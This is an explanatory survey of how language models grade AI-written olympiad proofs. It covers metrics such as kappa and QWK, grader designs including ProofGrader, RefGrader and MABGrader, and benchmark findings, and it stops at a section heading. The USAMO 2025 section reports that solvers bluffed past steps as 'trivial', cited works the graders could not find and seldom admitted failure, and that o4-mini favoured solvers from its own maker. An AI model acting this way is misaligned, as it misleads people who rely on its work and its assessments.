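# Automated Grading of AI-Written Mathematical Proofs: Reliability, Panels of Graders and Shared Errors

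## What does an automated proof grader do, and how is it measured?

Automated proof grading uses software, usually a large language model, to judge whether a written mathematical argument is correct. Language models now write long proofs in ordinary mathematical prose faster than experts can read them, so researchers use other models to grade the proofs. The *solver* is the model that writes the solution, and the *grader* is the system that marks it, either with a number or with accept or reject. Research papers also call the grader a judge, a verifier or an evaluator.

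Graders differ in the information they are given. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the grader a problem, a candidate solution and, optionally, a *reference solution* and a *marking scheme*. The reference solution is a correct proof to compare the candidate with, and the marking scheme, or rubric, lists what earns and loses points on that problem. Grading with neither document is called *reference-free*, and the grader then has to work out what a correct proof would need. Somebody can usually supply both documents for an olympiad problem but, as Ospanov and colleagues point out, nobody can for a new theorem.

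### Why a matching answer is not enough

Most mathematics benchmarks avoid proofs. They pose problems whose final answer is a single number or formula, and compare the solver's answer with the correct one. Software does this well. MathArena, a platform that tests models on newly published mathematics, first used a rule-based program that converted answers into symbolic expressions and checked whether they were equivalent. A language model replaced this program in August 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language model agreed with the true label for 99.65% of responses to the platform's earlier research questions.

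A correct final answer is weak evidence of a correct proof. In Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), each entry in row $n$ of Pascal's triangle (the single 1 at the top is row 0) is raised to the power $k$, and the sum of the results is divided by $n+1$. The problem is to find every positive integer $k$ for which this gives a whole number in every row. Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, so it gives $(2+2^k)/3$, which is an integer exactly when $k$ is even. This rules out every odd $k$, and a solver can then guess the correct answer, "all even $k$", without proving that every even $k$ works for every $n$, which is nearly the whole problem. A grader that checked only the final answer would give this guess full credit.

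Solvers do take such shortcuts. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) mentions pattern recognition and brute-force enumeration. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) lists circular arguments, extra assumptions added to the problem, and false lemmas that sound plausible. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) collects olympiad solutions that reach the correct answer through such shortcuts.

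Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured how often a correct final answer comes with an invalid proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, they took final-answer problems from MathArena, kept the solutions with correct answers, and had expert judges read the arguments. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer accuracy. Once the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% while o3 lost almost 30%, with a correct proof behind just 59.5% of its answers. Because the gap differs between solvers, subtracting the same amount from every final-answer score would not correct for it.

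Using a larger model does not by itself close the gap between right answers and valid reasoning. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), larger models found the right bound more often, but the share of solutions with both a right answer and valid steps did not rise as much. Logical gaps were the most common fault in the steps (an average failure rate of 85.0% across models), followed by generalising from toy cases (59.7%).

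Many problems have no final answer to match. Problem 1 of the same olympiad fixes positive integers $k$ and $d$ and asks for a proof that, for every sufficiently large odd $n$, the digits of $n^k$ in base $2n$ are all greater than $d$. The conclusion is given in the problem, so a person or a program has to read the solver's argument to grade it.

### Marks from 0 to 7, and where to draw the line

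Olympiad graders mark each problem out of seven and give partial credit. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) wrote a four-item marking scheme for Problem 1. A solution earns one point for a formula for each digit, three for rearranging that formula so that it is easy to bound, two for the bound itself, and one for choosing a large enough threshold for $n$. The last point also requires a proof that $n^k$ has at most $k$ digits.

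*RefGrader* (2025), a study of automated grading of competition proofs, briefly describes each mark from 0 to 7. A 0 means no progress, 1 a trace of understanding, 2 minor progress, 3 partial progress and 4 substantial progress. A proof with one small flaw gets a 5, one with negligible issues gets a 6, and a perfect proof gets a 7.

The scale does not settle which proofs count as correct. Many uses of a grader need a yes or a no, so researchers cut the scale somewhere, and they cut it in different places:

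- Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, pass only a 7, and report a second set of results that passes 6 as well.
- Mahdavi and colleagues pass 6 and above.
- *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) instructs its grader to pass anything that would earn 5 or more.
- Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, use another scale altogether, with six levels from 0 to 1, and pass at 0.9.

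The choice of pass mark can change whether a grader's decision counts as correct. Naik's and Mahdavi's teams both use expert marks from ProofBench, a collection of competition proofs, but a proof that an expert marked 6 counts as flawed in Naik's main results and sound in Mahdavi's. A grader that accepts this proof is therefore wrong by Naik's standard and right by Mahdavi's, so comparing two accuracy figures requires checking the pass mark behind each.

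### From USAMO 2025 to USAMO 2026

The USAMO has six problems worth seven points each, for a total of 42. In 2025 Petrov and colleagues tested eleven reasoning models on it, making four attempts per problem with each model. They ran the first models within hours of the problems' release. Their four human graders had all been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or had reached the final stage of selection for one. Two graders independently marked each solution. One weakness is that five of the models, including the top four, were added after the first round of grading, and their solutions were not fully anonymous.

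The best solver, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged only 12.6 points, or 30%, and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. On Problem 5, the one with the guessable answer, no solver averaged more than 0.3 out of 7. The first error in an attempt was most often faulty logic, and solvers often skipped the proof of a crucial step by calling it "trivial". All four of Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts at Problem 6 cited works that the graders could not find. Solvers almost never reported that they had failed to solve a problem; the notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 at Problem 2.

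The team then tried to automate the grading by giving three models the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked solution, and asking them to grade the same work. For six of the solvers, the table shows the experts' average total out of 42 and how far above or below it each model grader's total was. The last row gives the mean over all eleven solvers.

| Solver | Experts' total | o4-mini's difference | o3-mini's difference | Claude 3.7's difference |
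|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May) | 12.6 | −0.6 | +5.8 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | +3.5 | +9.3 | +9.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | +7.9 | +13.3 | +15.3 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | +5.9 | +22.6 | +17.6 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | +11.6 | +18.1 | +19.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | +10.2 | +18.6 | +16.2 |
| Mean of all eleven | 4.6 | +4.8 | +14.1 | +12.9 |

Two of the graders, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, gave points for unjustified reasoning. In the worst case, a total of 0.9 points from the experts became 19.5, about 22 times as much. The order of the solvers also changed, so dividing every score by the same factor would not correct the results. o3-mini ranked QwQ first with 23.8 points, while the experts ranked it near the bottom.

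o4-mini's grades were much closer to the experts', but it overscored solvers from OpenAI, its own maker, more than the others. On average, its scores exceeded the experts' by about 8.5 points for the four OpenAI solvers and by about 2.8 for the other seven. Petrov and colleagues concluded that it was unsuitable as a standalone grader.

Solvers then improved very quickly. On the IMO of July 2025, Balunovic and colleagues put the top models slightly below 40%. On USAMO 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 98.2% and GPT-5.4 a score of 95.2%, after a panel of three models had proposed marks and people had reviewed every solution. (The same paper says that the best model released before USAMO 2025 scored just below 5% on it. That fits the original DeepSeek-R1, with 2.0 points, but Petrov and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 10.3, as available before the problems became public.)

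A grader's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of good and bad proofs it was tested on. In 2025 almost every solution was bad, so a grader that rejected every proof would have been right most of the time. With a solver that scores 98%, the same grader would be wrong almost every time. The few remaining errors are also presumably harder to spot.

### Counting accepted and rejected proofs

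For example, suppose experts have read 100 proofs and found 30 sound and 70 flawed. A grader accepts 27 of the sound proofs and 14 of the flawed ones.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Flawed | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

The grader agrees with the experts on 27 + 56 = 83 proofs, so its *agreement*, or raw accuracy, is 83%. That is only 13 percentage points better than a program that rejects every proof, which would score 70%.

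The two kinds of error should be reported separately. *False acceptance* means passing a flawed proof, which happened here in 14 of 70 cases, or 20%. *False rejection* means failing a sound proof, which happened in 3 of 30, or 10%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the success rates on the two groups. Here those rates are 90% on sound proofs and 80% on flawed ones, which gives 85%. The program that rejects everything gets 100% on flawed proofs and 0% on sound ones, so its score drops to 50%.

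*Precision* is the probability that an accepted proof is sound, which is what a user holding one wants to know. Of the 41 accepted proofs, 27 are sound, so precision is 66%. A grader can therefore accept only a fifth of flawed proofs and still have about a third of the proofs it accepts be flawed.

Precision also depends on the share of proofs that are sound. If the same grader, with the same error rates, grades 100 proofs of which only 10 are sound, it accepts 9 sound proofs and 18 flawed ones, so its precision falls to 33%.

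The share of accepted proofs that are sound varies widely. In *LemmaBench* (2026), a benchmark of lemmas from research mathematics, human experts confirmed 67–83% of the proofs that a model had accepted. A grader can keep its false rejection rate low by accepting nearly every proof. One grader that Mahdavi and colleagues tested on olympiad proofs accepted 99.9% of the sound ones, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were sound.

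*Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the grader kept its acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random. In the example the experts pass 30% of the proofs and the grader passes 41%, so $p_e = 0.30 \times 0.41 + 0.70 \times 0.59 = 0.536$ and $\kappa = (0.83 - 0.536)/(1 - 0.536) \approx 0.63$. The value of $\kappa$ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a grader that rejects every proof.

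The correction matters in practice. The test portion of *The Open Proof Corpus* holds 292 proofs, of which 36% are correct, so rejecting every proof would score 64%. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that ignores the mathematics and scored 65.07%. It rejects any proof whose problem contains the word "triangle", accepts any remaining proof that contains three hyphens in a row, and rejects the rest. The rule works because solvers often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with hyphens.

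Two judges who graded the same proof for that corpus agreed about 90% of the time, so the expert labels also contain errors.

Researchers use "false positive" in opposite senses. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), it means accepting a wrong or empty answer. Naik and colleagues use it to mean rejecting a correct proof, and "false negative" to mean accepting a flawed one, which makes sense if the test is for errors. Balanced accuracy is the same under either convention, but precision is not. Under the second convention, it could mean the share of rejected proofs that are flawed (56 of 59 in the example, or 95%) rather than the share of accepted proofs that are correct (66%). The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this ambiguity.

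### Comparing marks on the full scale

When the grader gives marks from 0 to 7, a near miss should cost less than a wild one. *Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) extends kappa to do this. In the form that Ospanov and colleagues use,

$$\mathrm{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{grader}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}.$$

$D_{\text{grader}}$ is the total disagreement between the grader's marks and the experts'. Each proof adds the square of the difference between its two marks, divided by 49, the square of the largest possible difference. A one-point disagreement therefore adds 1/49, while giving a 7 to a proof the experts marked 0 adds 1. $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the total expected if the two sets of marks were independent but each kept its overall distribution. With only two possible marks, QWK equals Cohen's kappa. Ospanov and colleagues treat a QWK of 0.70, a figure from research on automated scoring in education,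 as a rough minimum for an acceptable grader, but note that it is not a universal rule.

Papers also report simpler statistics, each of which misses something. *Correlation* (Pearson's $r$) measures whether the grader's marks rise and fall with the experts'. Suppose experts give four proofs 0, 1, 4 and 5, and the grader gives 2, 3, 6 and 7. The correlation is a perfect 1.0 although every mark is two points too high. QWK is only 0.68 because it takes the shift into account.

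*Mean error*, or bias, is the average of the grader's mark minus the experts' mark, so it reveals that inflation (+2). But opposite errors cancel. A grader that gives 3 to a proof worth 0 and 4 to a proof worth 7 has a mean error of zero, while its *mean absolute error*, which ignores the sign, is 3. Something like this cancellation happens in practice. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a grader called ProofGrader was more than one point too generous on 10.8% of solutions and more than one point too harsh on 12.2%.

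Pass/fail figures can also hide large errors in the marks. The grader in *RefGrader* tended to overmark weak and partial solutions (those worth 0 to 4), yet it separated correct from incorrect solutions well when the threshold was 5. If a proof worth 1 receives a 4, it still fails, so the pass/fail count treats the verdict as correct despite the three-point error. That error may be harmless to someone deciding whether to trust a finished proof, but it matters when awarding partial credit or ranking solvers by their total marks, as in the USAMO table.

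## How does a language model turn a solution into a mark?

The simplest method, *single-pass* grading, calls a language model once. A program puts the problem and the candidate solution into a template, adds a reference solution and a marking scheme if available, sends the text to the model, and reads the mark from the reply. More elaborate graders mostly combine several such calls.

The template also sets out how to grade and how to report the result. In *RefGrader*, the model has to check each step, search for seven kinds of fallacy (such as circular reasoning and proof by example) and choose a mark from 0 to 7. ProofGrader's template requires a mark, a written assessment and a list of errors, each between fixed tags so that a program can find them. MathArena's template requires a separate entry for every item on the marking scheme, with the points awarded and the reason.

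RefGrader's single-pass format and ProofGrader's both put the mark before the analysis. This matters little for a reasoning model, which works through the proof in separate text before it replies. GPT-4o has no such stage, so it has to give a mark before it has written anything about the proof. This may be one reason it grades so badly in the results below.

### Where partial credit goes wrong

RefGrader first tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a single pass, without a reference solution or marking scheme, on two collections of solutions. The first came from MathArena's expert-marked solutions to the 2025 IMO and USAMO, with most of the zeros removed so that they would not dominate the collection. The second held 90 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro to problems from the IMO Shortlist, from which each year's olympiad problems are chosen. Experts marked these from 1 to 4, and RefGrader converted the marks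 to 1, 3, 5 and 7.

On the MathArena solutions, the grader's marks differed from the experts' by 2.32 points on average. Giving every solution the average mark would have reduced that error to about 1.87. The grader also did slightly worse than a constant mark on the Shortlist, with an error of 1.76 against 1.68. Yet its marks correlated fairly well with the experts' (0.67 on MathArena and 0.60 on the Shortlist). Its errors were large because, as mentioned earlier, it overmarked weak solutions, almost never giving less than 3.

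A grader can reject a proof after finding one fatal gap. Giving partial credit is harder, because the grader has to judge how much of a full proof the attempt has completed, and the attempt may follow an approach that the grader cannot complete itself. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, the study behind ProofGrader, provides some evidence for this. On problems where o3's own solutions earned 2 points or less, o3 gave marks that were 1.4 points too high on average when it graded without a reference solution or marking scheme.

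### A flawed solution and its marking scheme

A marking scheme sets out in advance the steps a solution is expected to take. The four-item scheme given earlier, for example, is for Problem 1 of USAMO 2025, which asks for a proof that the digits of $n^k$ in base $2n$ all exceed $d$ once the odd number $n$ is large enough. Ospanov and colleagues give the following short solution, which has one deliberate gap.

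**Formula for each digit: 1 out of 1.** Let $a_i$ be the digit in position $i$, counting from 0 on the right. The solution correctly writes

$$a_i=\left\lfloor \frac{n^k}{(2n)^i}\right\rfloor \bmod 2n.$$

**Rearranging the formula: 3 out of 3.** It cancels $n^i$ and takes the remainder before dividing by $2^i$:

$$a_i=\left\lfloor \frac{n^{k-i} \bmod 2^{i+1}n}{2^i}\right\rfloor.$$

The solution earns 2 out of 2 for bounding the digit. The numerator is a multiple of $n$, because $n$ divides both $n^{k-i}$ and $2^{i+1}n$. It is not zero, because $n^{k-i}$ is odd and $2^{i+1}n$ is even. So it is at least $n$, and the digit is at least $\lfloor n/2^i\rfloor$.

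The solution gets 0 out of 1 for choosing the threshold. It takes $n>2^{k-1}(d+1)$, which makes $a_i$ larger than $d$ for every $i$ from 0 to $k-1$, but it never shows that $n^k$ has no further digits. That step is required for the point and would have taken one line, since $n^k<(2n)^k$ means that $n^k$ has at most $k$ digits.

The total is 6 out of 7. The method is sound. For example, with $k=2$, $d=1$ and $n=5$, the base $2n$ is 10 and the number $n^k$ is 25, whose digits both exceed 1.

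Without the scheme, a grader would have to decide how many points, if any, to deduct for the missing line. The scheme specifies the deduction, so the grader only has to add up the points for each item. This works here only because the flaw is in the last item. If the digit formula had been wrong, everything after it would have been an argument about the wrong quantity, and a grader that judged each item separately could still award most of the points.

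### ProofGrader: which ingredients matter?

The ProofGrader team built ProofBench to measure what each ingredient of a grader contributes. It contains 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one solution per problem, and experts marked the 435 solutions from 0 to 7.

A model wrote the marking schemes too. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each problem with its reference solutions and had it produce three lists:

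- checkpoints that earn points, at least four of the seven going to the main idea;
- observations that earn nothing, such as restating the problem;
- deductions for typical mistakes, of which only the largest applies.

The experts judged about 85% of the resulting schemes to be reasonable and of high quality. During development, they complained mainly that many schemes gave points for just stating a lemma or formula. The schemes also tended to follow the official solution, so a solution that took a different approach and proved a weaker but useful result could earn no credit for it.

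The experts used the scheme as a guide when marking the solutions and gave credit for valid alternatives. For the 41% of solutions that more than one expert marked, the marks fell within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. The experts could also consult an AI-written judgment of each solution. If these judgments influenced their marks, automated graders will look somewhat better on ProofBench than they should.

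The team then searched for the combination of model, documents, instructions and workflow that gave the smallest error. The table gives the mean absolute error, in points, for six models in a single pass.

| Grader | Neither document | Reference solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
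| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every model, and more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the scheme improved only o3's results and made the other five models' results slightly or clearly worse.

The team concluded that the choice of model matters far more than the choice of documents. The table doesn't support this very well, at least for the reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 with a marking scheme had an error of 1.30, lower than o3's error of 1.68 with neither document.

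Much of the benefit came from lower marks for bad proofs. Without the documents, o3 over-marked solutions worth 0 to 2 by an average of 1.7 points. It gave one solution to a 2022 Putnam problem full marks as "essentially correct". With both documents, it gave the same solution 1 point because it found that an inequality in the proof fails for some values. The team read the 20 cases where the two versions of o3 disagreed most, and in 80% of them the proof was polished but had a basic logical error.

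The other design choices changed the error by roughly a tenth of a point. o3 did best with flexible instructions, which let it match a different valid method to equivalent checkpoints. o4-mini and Gemini did better with strict instructions to follow the scheme. A two-stage workflow, in which the model first judged the proof right or wrong and listed its errors, lowered o4-mini's error from 1.37 to 1.25 but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. Single o3 runs had an average error of 0.98, and taking the median of five runs lowered it to 0.93.

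ProofGrader combines the best of these by using o3 with both documents, flexible instructions and repeated runs. The team also used it to choose the best of 16 solutions to a problem.

ProofGrader's error of 0.93 is probably optimistic for a new problem, because it used the same marking schemes as the experts. When Gemini wrote fresh schemes from the same prompt, the error of a single o3 pass rose from 0.96 to 1.16, and with schemes written by o3 it was 1.20. (The paper's appendix calls the original schemes "human", but Gemini wrote those as well.) The higher errors are the relevant ones for someone who generates a scheme for an unmarked problem.

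ProofGrader can also take marks off twice for the same mistake, once because the mistake keeps the solution from meeting several checkpoints and again as a deduction. It sometimes penalises a false start that a human marker would ignore because the solver later abandons it for a correct proof.

### RefGrader: a scheme for each approach

A marking scheme written around one official solution fits badly when the candidate takes another route. RefGrader collects many solutions to the problem from the Art of Problem Solving forum and bases the scheme on the most similar one. It does this in five steps, each a separate call to Gemini 2.5 Pro:

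1. Group the forum solutions by their sequence of main ideas, and keep one from each group.
2. Find the group whose ideas match the candidate's most closely, giving priority to a match from the beginning.
3. Break that group's solution into two to five main steps, each with smaller steps under it.
4. Divide the seven points among the main steps, and set deductions for missing smaller steps.
5. Look for errors in the candidate and for contradictions with the reference, trace which later claims depend on each error, and then award the points.

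Steps 1, 3 and 4 don't depend on the candidate, so a user can run them once per problem and reuse the results. Each new solution then needs only matching and grading.

The team also tried different ways of dividing the points. One version gives more points for ideas that are hard to think of, and another gives points for reaching intermediate results by any method. The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by QWK.

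| Grader | MathArena | IMO Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Matched reference, no marking scheme | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| All five steps | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Five steps, more points for harder ideas | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Five steps, points for intermediate results | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Five steps, both changes | 0.68 | 0.64 |

With points for intermediate results, the mean absolute error fell from 2.32 to 1.26 on MathArena and from 1.76 to 1.20 on the Shortlist. Most of the gain on MathArena comes from the scheme, which agrees with ProofGrader's results, but on the Shortlist the matched reference contributes nearly as much as the scheme. Averaging repeated single passes on the Shortlist brought no consistent gain, so extra computation does not explain the improvement. The differences among the five-step versions are small, and the Shortlist collection has only 90 solutions, so they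 are weak evidence that one version is better than another.

One weak point is that none of RefGrader's five steps checks whether the forum solution used as the reference is correct. The prompt for step 1 keeps attempts that are "potentially incorrect" and prefers short ones, but the prompt for step 5 describes the reference as guaranteed correct. If the reference is wrong, RefGrader could mark down a correct solution for contradicting it.

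### When a marking scheme makes grading worse

Ospanov and colleagues found that a scheme can also make a model's grading worse. They tested models on 48 solutions, all USAMO 2025 proofs in which people had planted errors. Three of the models agreed less with the experts when given the reference solution and the scheme than when given neither. QWK fell from 0.18 to 0.08 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.46 to 0.42 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.37 to 0.28 for Kimi-K2.5.

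The clearest case is a solution to Problem 6 that experts marked 0. It sets up the wrong graph and then applies Hall's theorem, a standard result about matchings, to it. Without the documents, Kimi-K2.5 listed six major faults and gave an average mark of 0.69 over 16 attempts. With them, it gave 7 all 16 times and described the same construction as "a viable reformulation".

The likely cause is that a marking scheme lists the steps of a correct proof, such as defining a graph, applying Hall's theorem and reducing the problem. A wrong proof that appears to take the same steps matches every item. The grader checks the items one at a time and does not account for how the later ones depend on the first.

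Larger models can make this mistake too. On a worthless solution to the same problem, Gemini 3 Pro took points off for the faulty definition but gave full credit for the steps that relied on it. Its most common mark over 16 attempts was 6. Taking more samples would not have helped much, because Gemini's 16 attempts agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions.

### MABGrader: arguing for every mark

Ospanov and colleagues designed MABGrader to avoid this kind of repeated error. For each whole mark from 0 to 7, it prompts the model to assume that the mark is right and write the best justification for it. The same model then rates how fair each justification is, from 1 to 5. MABGrader converts each rating $\tilde r$ into a reward between 0 and 1, $r=(\tilde r-1)/4$.

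Ratings vary, so some justifications deserve a second look. Choosing which ones is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts, who must divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and those that might turn out better. Here each mark is a machine and each rating is a play. MABGrader uses a standard rule called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". It rates every justification once, and then in round $t$ it examines the mark

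$$g_t=\arg\max_{g\in\{0,\dots,7\}}\left[\hat\mu_g(t)+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g(t)}}\right].$$

Here $\hat\mu_g(t)$ is the average reward so far for mark $g$, and $N_g(t)$ is the number of times the model has rated it. The second term is a bonus for marks with few ratings, and $c$ sets its size. Ospanov and colleagues used $c=0.25$ and 16 ratings per solution, which leaves eight ratings to allocate after the first pass through the marks.

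Suppose the first ratings are 1 for the case for 6, 0.75 for the case for 5, and 0.5 or less for all the others. In round 9 every mark has the same bonus, so the rule selects 6 again. If the second rating is only 0.5, the average for 6 drops to 0.75 and its bonus shrinks to 0.38, for a total of 1.13. The case for 5 now scores 0.75 + 0.54 = 1.29, so the model examines that next. The final grade is the mark with the best rating at the end.

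The table compares MABGrader with the most common mark in 16 single passes, again using QWK on the 48 solutions. All the graders had the reference solution and the marking scheme.

| Model | Majority of 16, MathArena's template | Majority of 16, ProofGrader's template | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
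| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The gain for Qwen3.5-27B is large, from 0.30 to 0.57. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash it is only 0.02, and switching to ProofGrader's template gives the same gain without the bandit. The mean errors suggest that this is because MABGrader mainly corrects overly generous marking. With MathArena's template, Qwen's majority marks were 1.81 points too high on average and Gemini's 1.38 too high, whereas DeepSeek's were already 0.62 too low. MABGrader can also overcorrect, as it did with Qwen, whose marks ended up 0.98 points too low.

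Ospanov and colleagues report an overall improvement over ProofGrader of 26.4%. This matches the average of the four models' relative gains over the middle column, which range from zero for DeepSeek to 39% for Qwen. The middle column differs from the finished ProofGrader. It uses the strict version of ProofGrader's instructions, while the finished ProofGrader uses the flexible version and runs on o3.

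The bandit rule saves computation but adds little accuracy. When Qwen rated each of the eight justifications once and took the best, QWK was 0.40. Rating each one five times, for 40 ratings in total, raised it to 0.56. The bandit reached 0.57 with 16 ratings. The improvement over a majority vote comes from writing a justification for every mark and rating those justifications more than once. MABGrader still needs 24 calls, eight to write the justifications and 16 to rate them, while the majority vote needs 16.

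MABGrader's mark can also depend on how it breaks ties. In one solution to Problem 5, which experts marked 5, an algebraic step is off by one. All 16 of Gemini's single passes treated this as a slip and gave 7. MABGrader produced cases for both 7 (a slip) and 5 (a real gap), and the judge gave both the top rating. MABGrader returned 5 only because it broke the tie in favour of the lower mark. The paper says the method breaks ties at random, which would sometimes have returned 7.

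Ospanov and colleagues also chose $c=0.25$ by trying five values on the same 48 solutions. DeepSeek's QWK ranged from 0.61 to 0.66 across those values, a spread much larger than a 0.02 difference between two graders. Kimi-K2.5 did best without the documents, scoring 0.37, slightly more than MABGrader achieved with them.

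## Does checking each step separately catch more errors?

A grader that reads a whole proof can overlook a bad step because the steps around it look right. In step-level checking, the grader judges each step individually, often with a separate model call for each. In several tests, this caught more flaws than a single reading of the proof. It can also reject sound proofs more often, and some of the gain comes from other changes researchers made at the same time.

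### What a checker needs for each step

To judge a step, a checker has to know which facts the step may use. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, sorts them into three sets. The *local context* $\Gamma_i$ holds the facts, definitions and assumptions from the proof itself. The *global knowledge* $\Sigma_i$ holds theorems from outside the proof, and the *background theory* $\mathcal{T}_i$ covers routine algebra and logic. Step $i$ is valid if its claim $a_i$ follows from them:

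$$\Gamma_i \cup \Sigma_i \vdash_{\mathcal{T}_i} a_i$$

For example, the usual proof that $\sqrt 2$ is irrational assumes that $\sqrt 2=a/b$ in lowest terms and derives $a^2=2b^2$. A later step concludes that $a$ is even. Its local context is that $a$ is an integer and $a^2$ is even, and the outside theorem is that an integer with an even square is even. If the proof had not established that $a$ is an integer, the theorem would not apply and the step would fail.

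The local context changes as the proof goes on. An assumption made for one case applies only within that case, so a checker that collects every earlier statement could accept a step that uses an assumption from the wrong case.

Systems also differ in where they divide a solution. ParaStepVerifier, the checker from *Right Is Not Enough*, follows the solver's own step breaks and joins very short steps to the next one. Its grader sees the whole solution, including later steps, but must judge each step using only the problem and the earlier steps. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead divides solutions by number of lines.

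A more ambitious approach is to rewrite the proof before checking it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn the proof into modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument written out. Each module lists the other results it uses, and these links cannot form a loop, which rules out circular arguments. The checker sees one module at a time, with the statements of the results that module uses but not their proofs. The rewriting model may repair a mistake or add a new one, so another model call compares each module with the original proof.

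### The first error, or every error?

Suppose a five-step proof makes a false claim in step 2. Steps 3 and 5 rely on that claim, but step 4 does not. A checker that looks for the first error reports step 2 and stops. Barkallah's checker assumes earlier results are correct, so it also flags only step 2, provided steps 3 and 5 would follow if the claim were true.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts steps 2, 3 and 5 as wrong. Many examiners give credit for correct work that follows an earlier mistake, a practice known as "error carried forward". *Hard2Verify* gives no such credit, because a competition proof has to be entirely correct to earn full marks.

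Finding one real error is enough to reject a proof, but the first one may be trivial. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts therefore read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. Model-written proofs often contain a minor slip before a fatal error. A checker that stops at the slip correctly rejects such a proof, but for the wrong reason. It also rejects proofs in which the slip is the only fault and a small correction would fix it.

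### From process reward models to Hard2Verify

An early way to automate step checking was the *process reward model*, which is trained to score each step of a solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first incorrect step. They then trained a version of GPT-4 to predict the labels. They scored each solution by the probability that every step was correct, calculated by multiplying the probabilities for the steps.

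They used the score to pick the best of 100 solutions to questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The chosen solution had the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% when the choice was made by a model trained only on whether final answers were right. This was good evidence that step labels help to find correct answers, but weak evidence about proofs, since nobody checked whether every step of the chosen solutions was valid.

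For Hard2Verify, experts spent over 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. The experts counted a step as wrong if it lacked enough justification. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

Process reward models did badly on Hard2Verify. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 at finding the first error, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench, an older and easier benchmark. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on flawed and sound solutions, which is low if either rate is low. Pandit and colleagues argue that such models measure whether a step could still lead to the right final answer, not whether the step is justified.

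Strong general-purpose models did better. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on individual steps, while GPT-4.1 had 56.2%. The weakest models accepted nearly every step.

Strong models also found the first error more reliably when they had to label every step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced accuracy on this task was 52.5% when the prompt asked directly for the first error and 66.1% when the model labelled every step and the team took the first one marked wrong. GPT-5 improved from 70.6% to 76.7%. Several weaker models got worse on the harmonic-mean score. All of these graders labelled the steps in a single reply, so the gain came from having to judge every step rather than from separate calls.

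### Do separate calls help?

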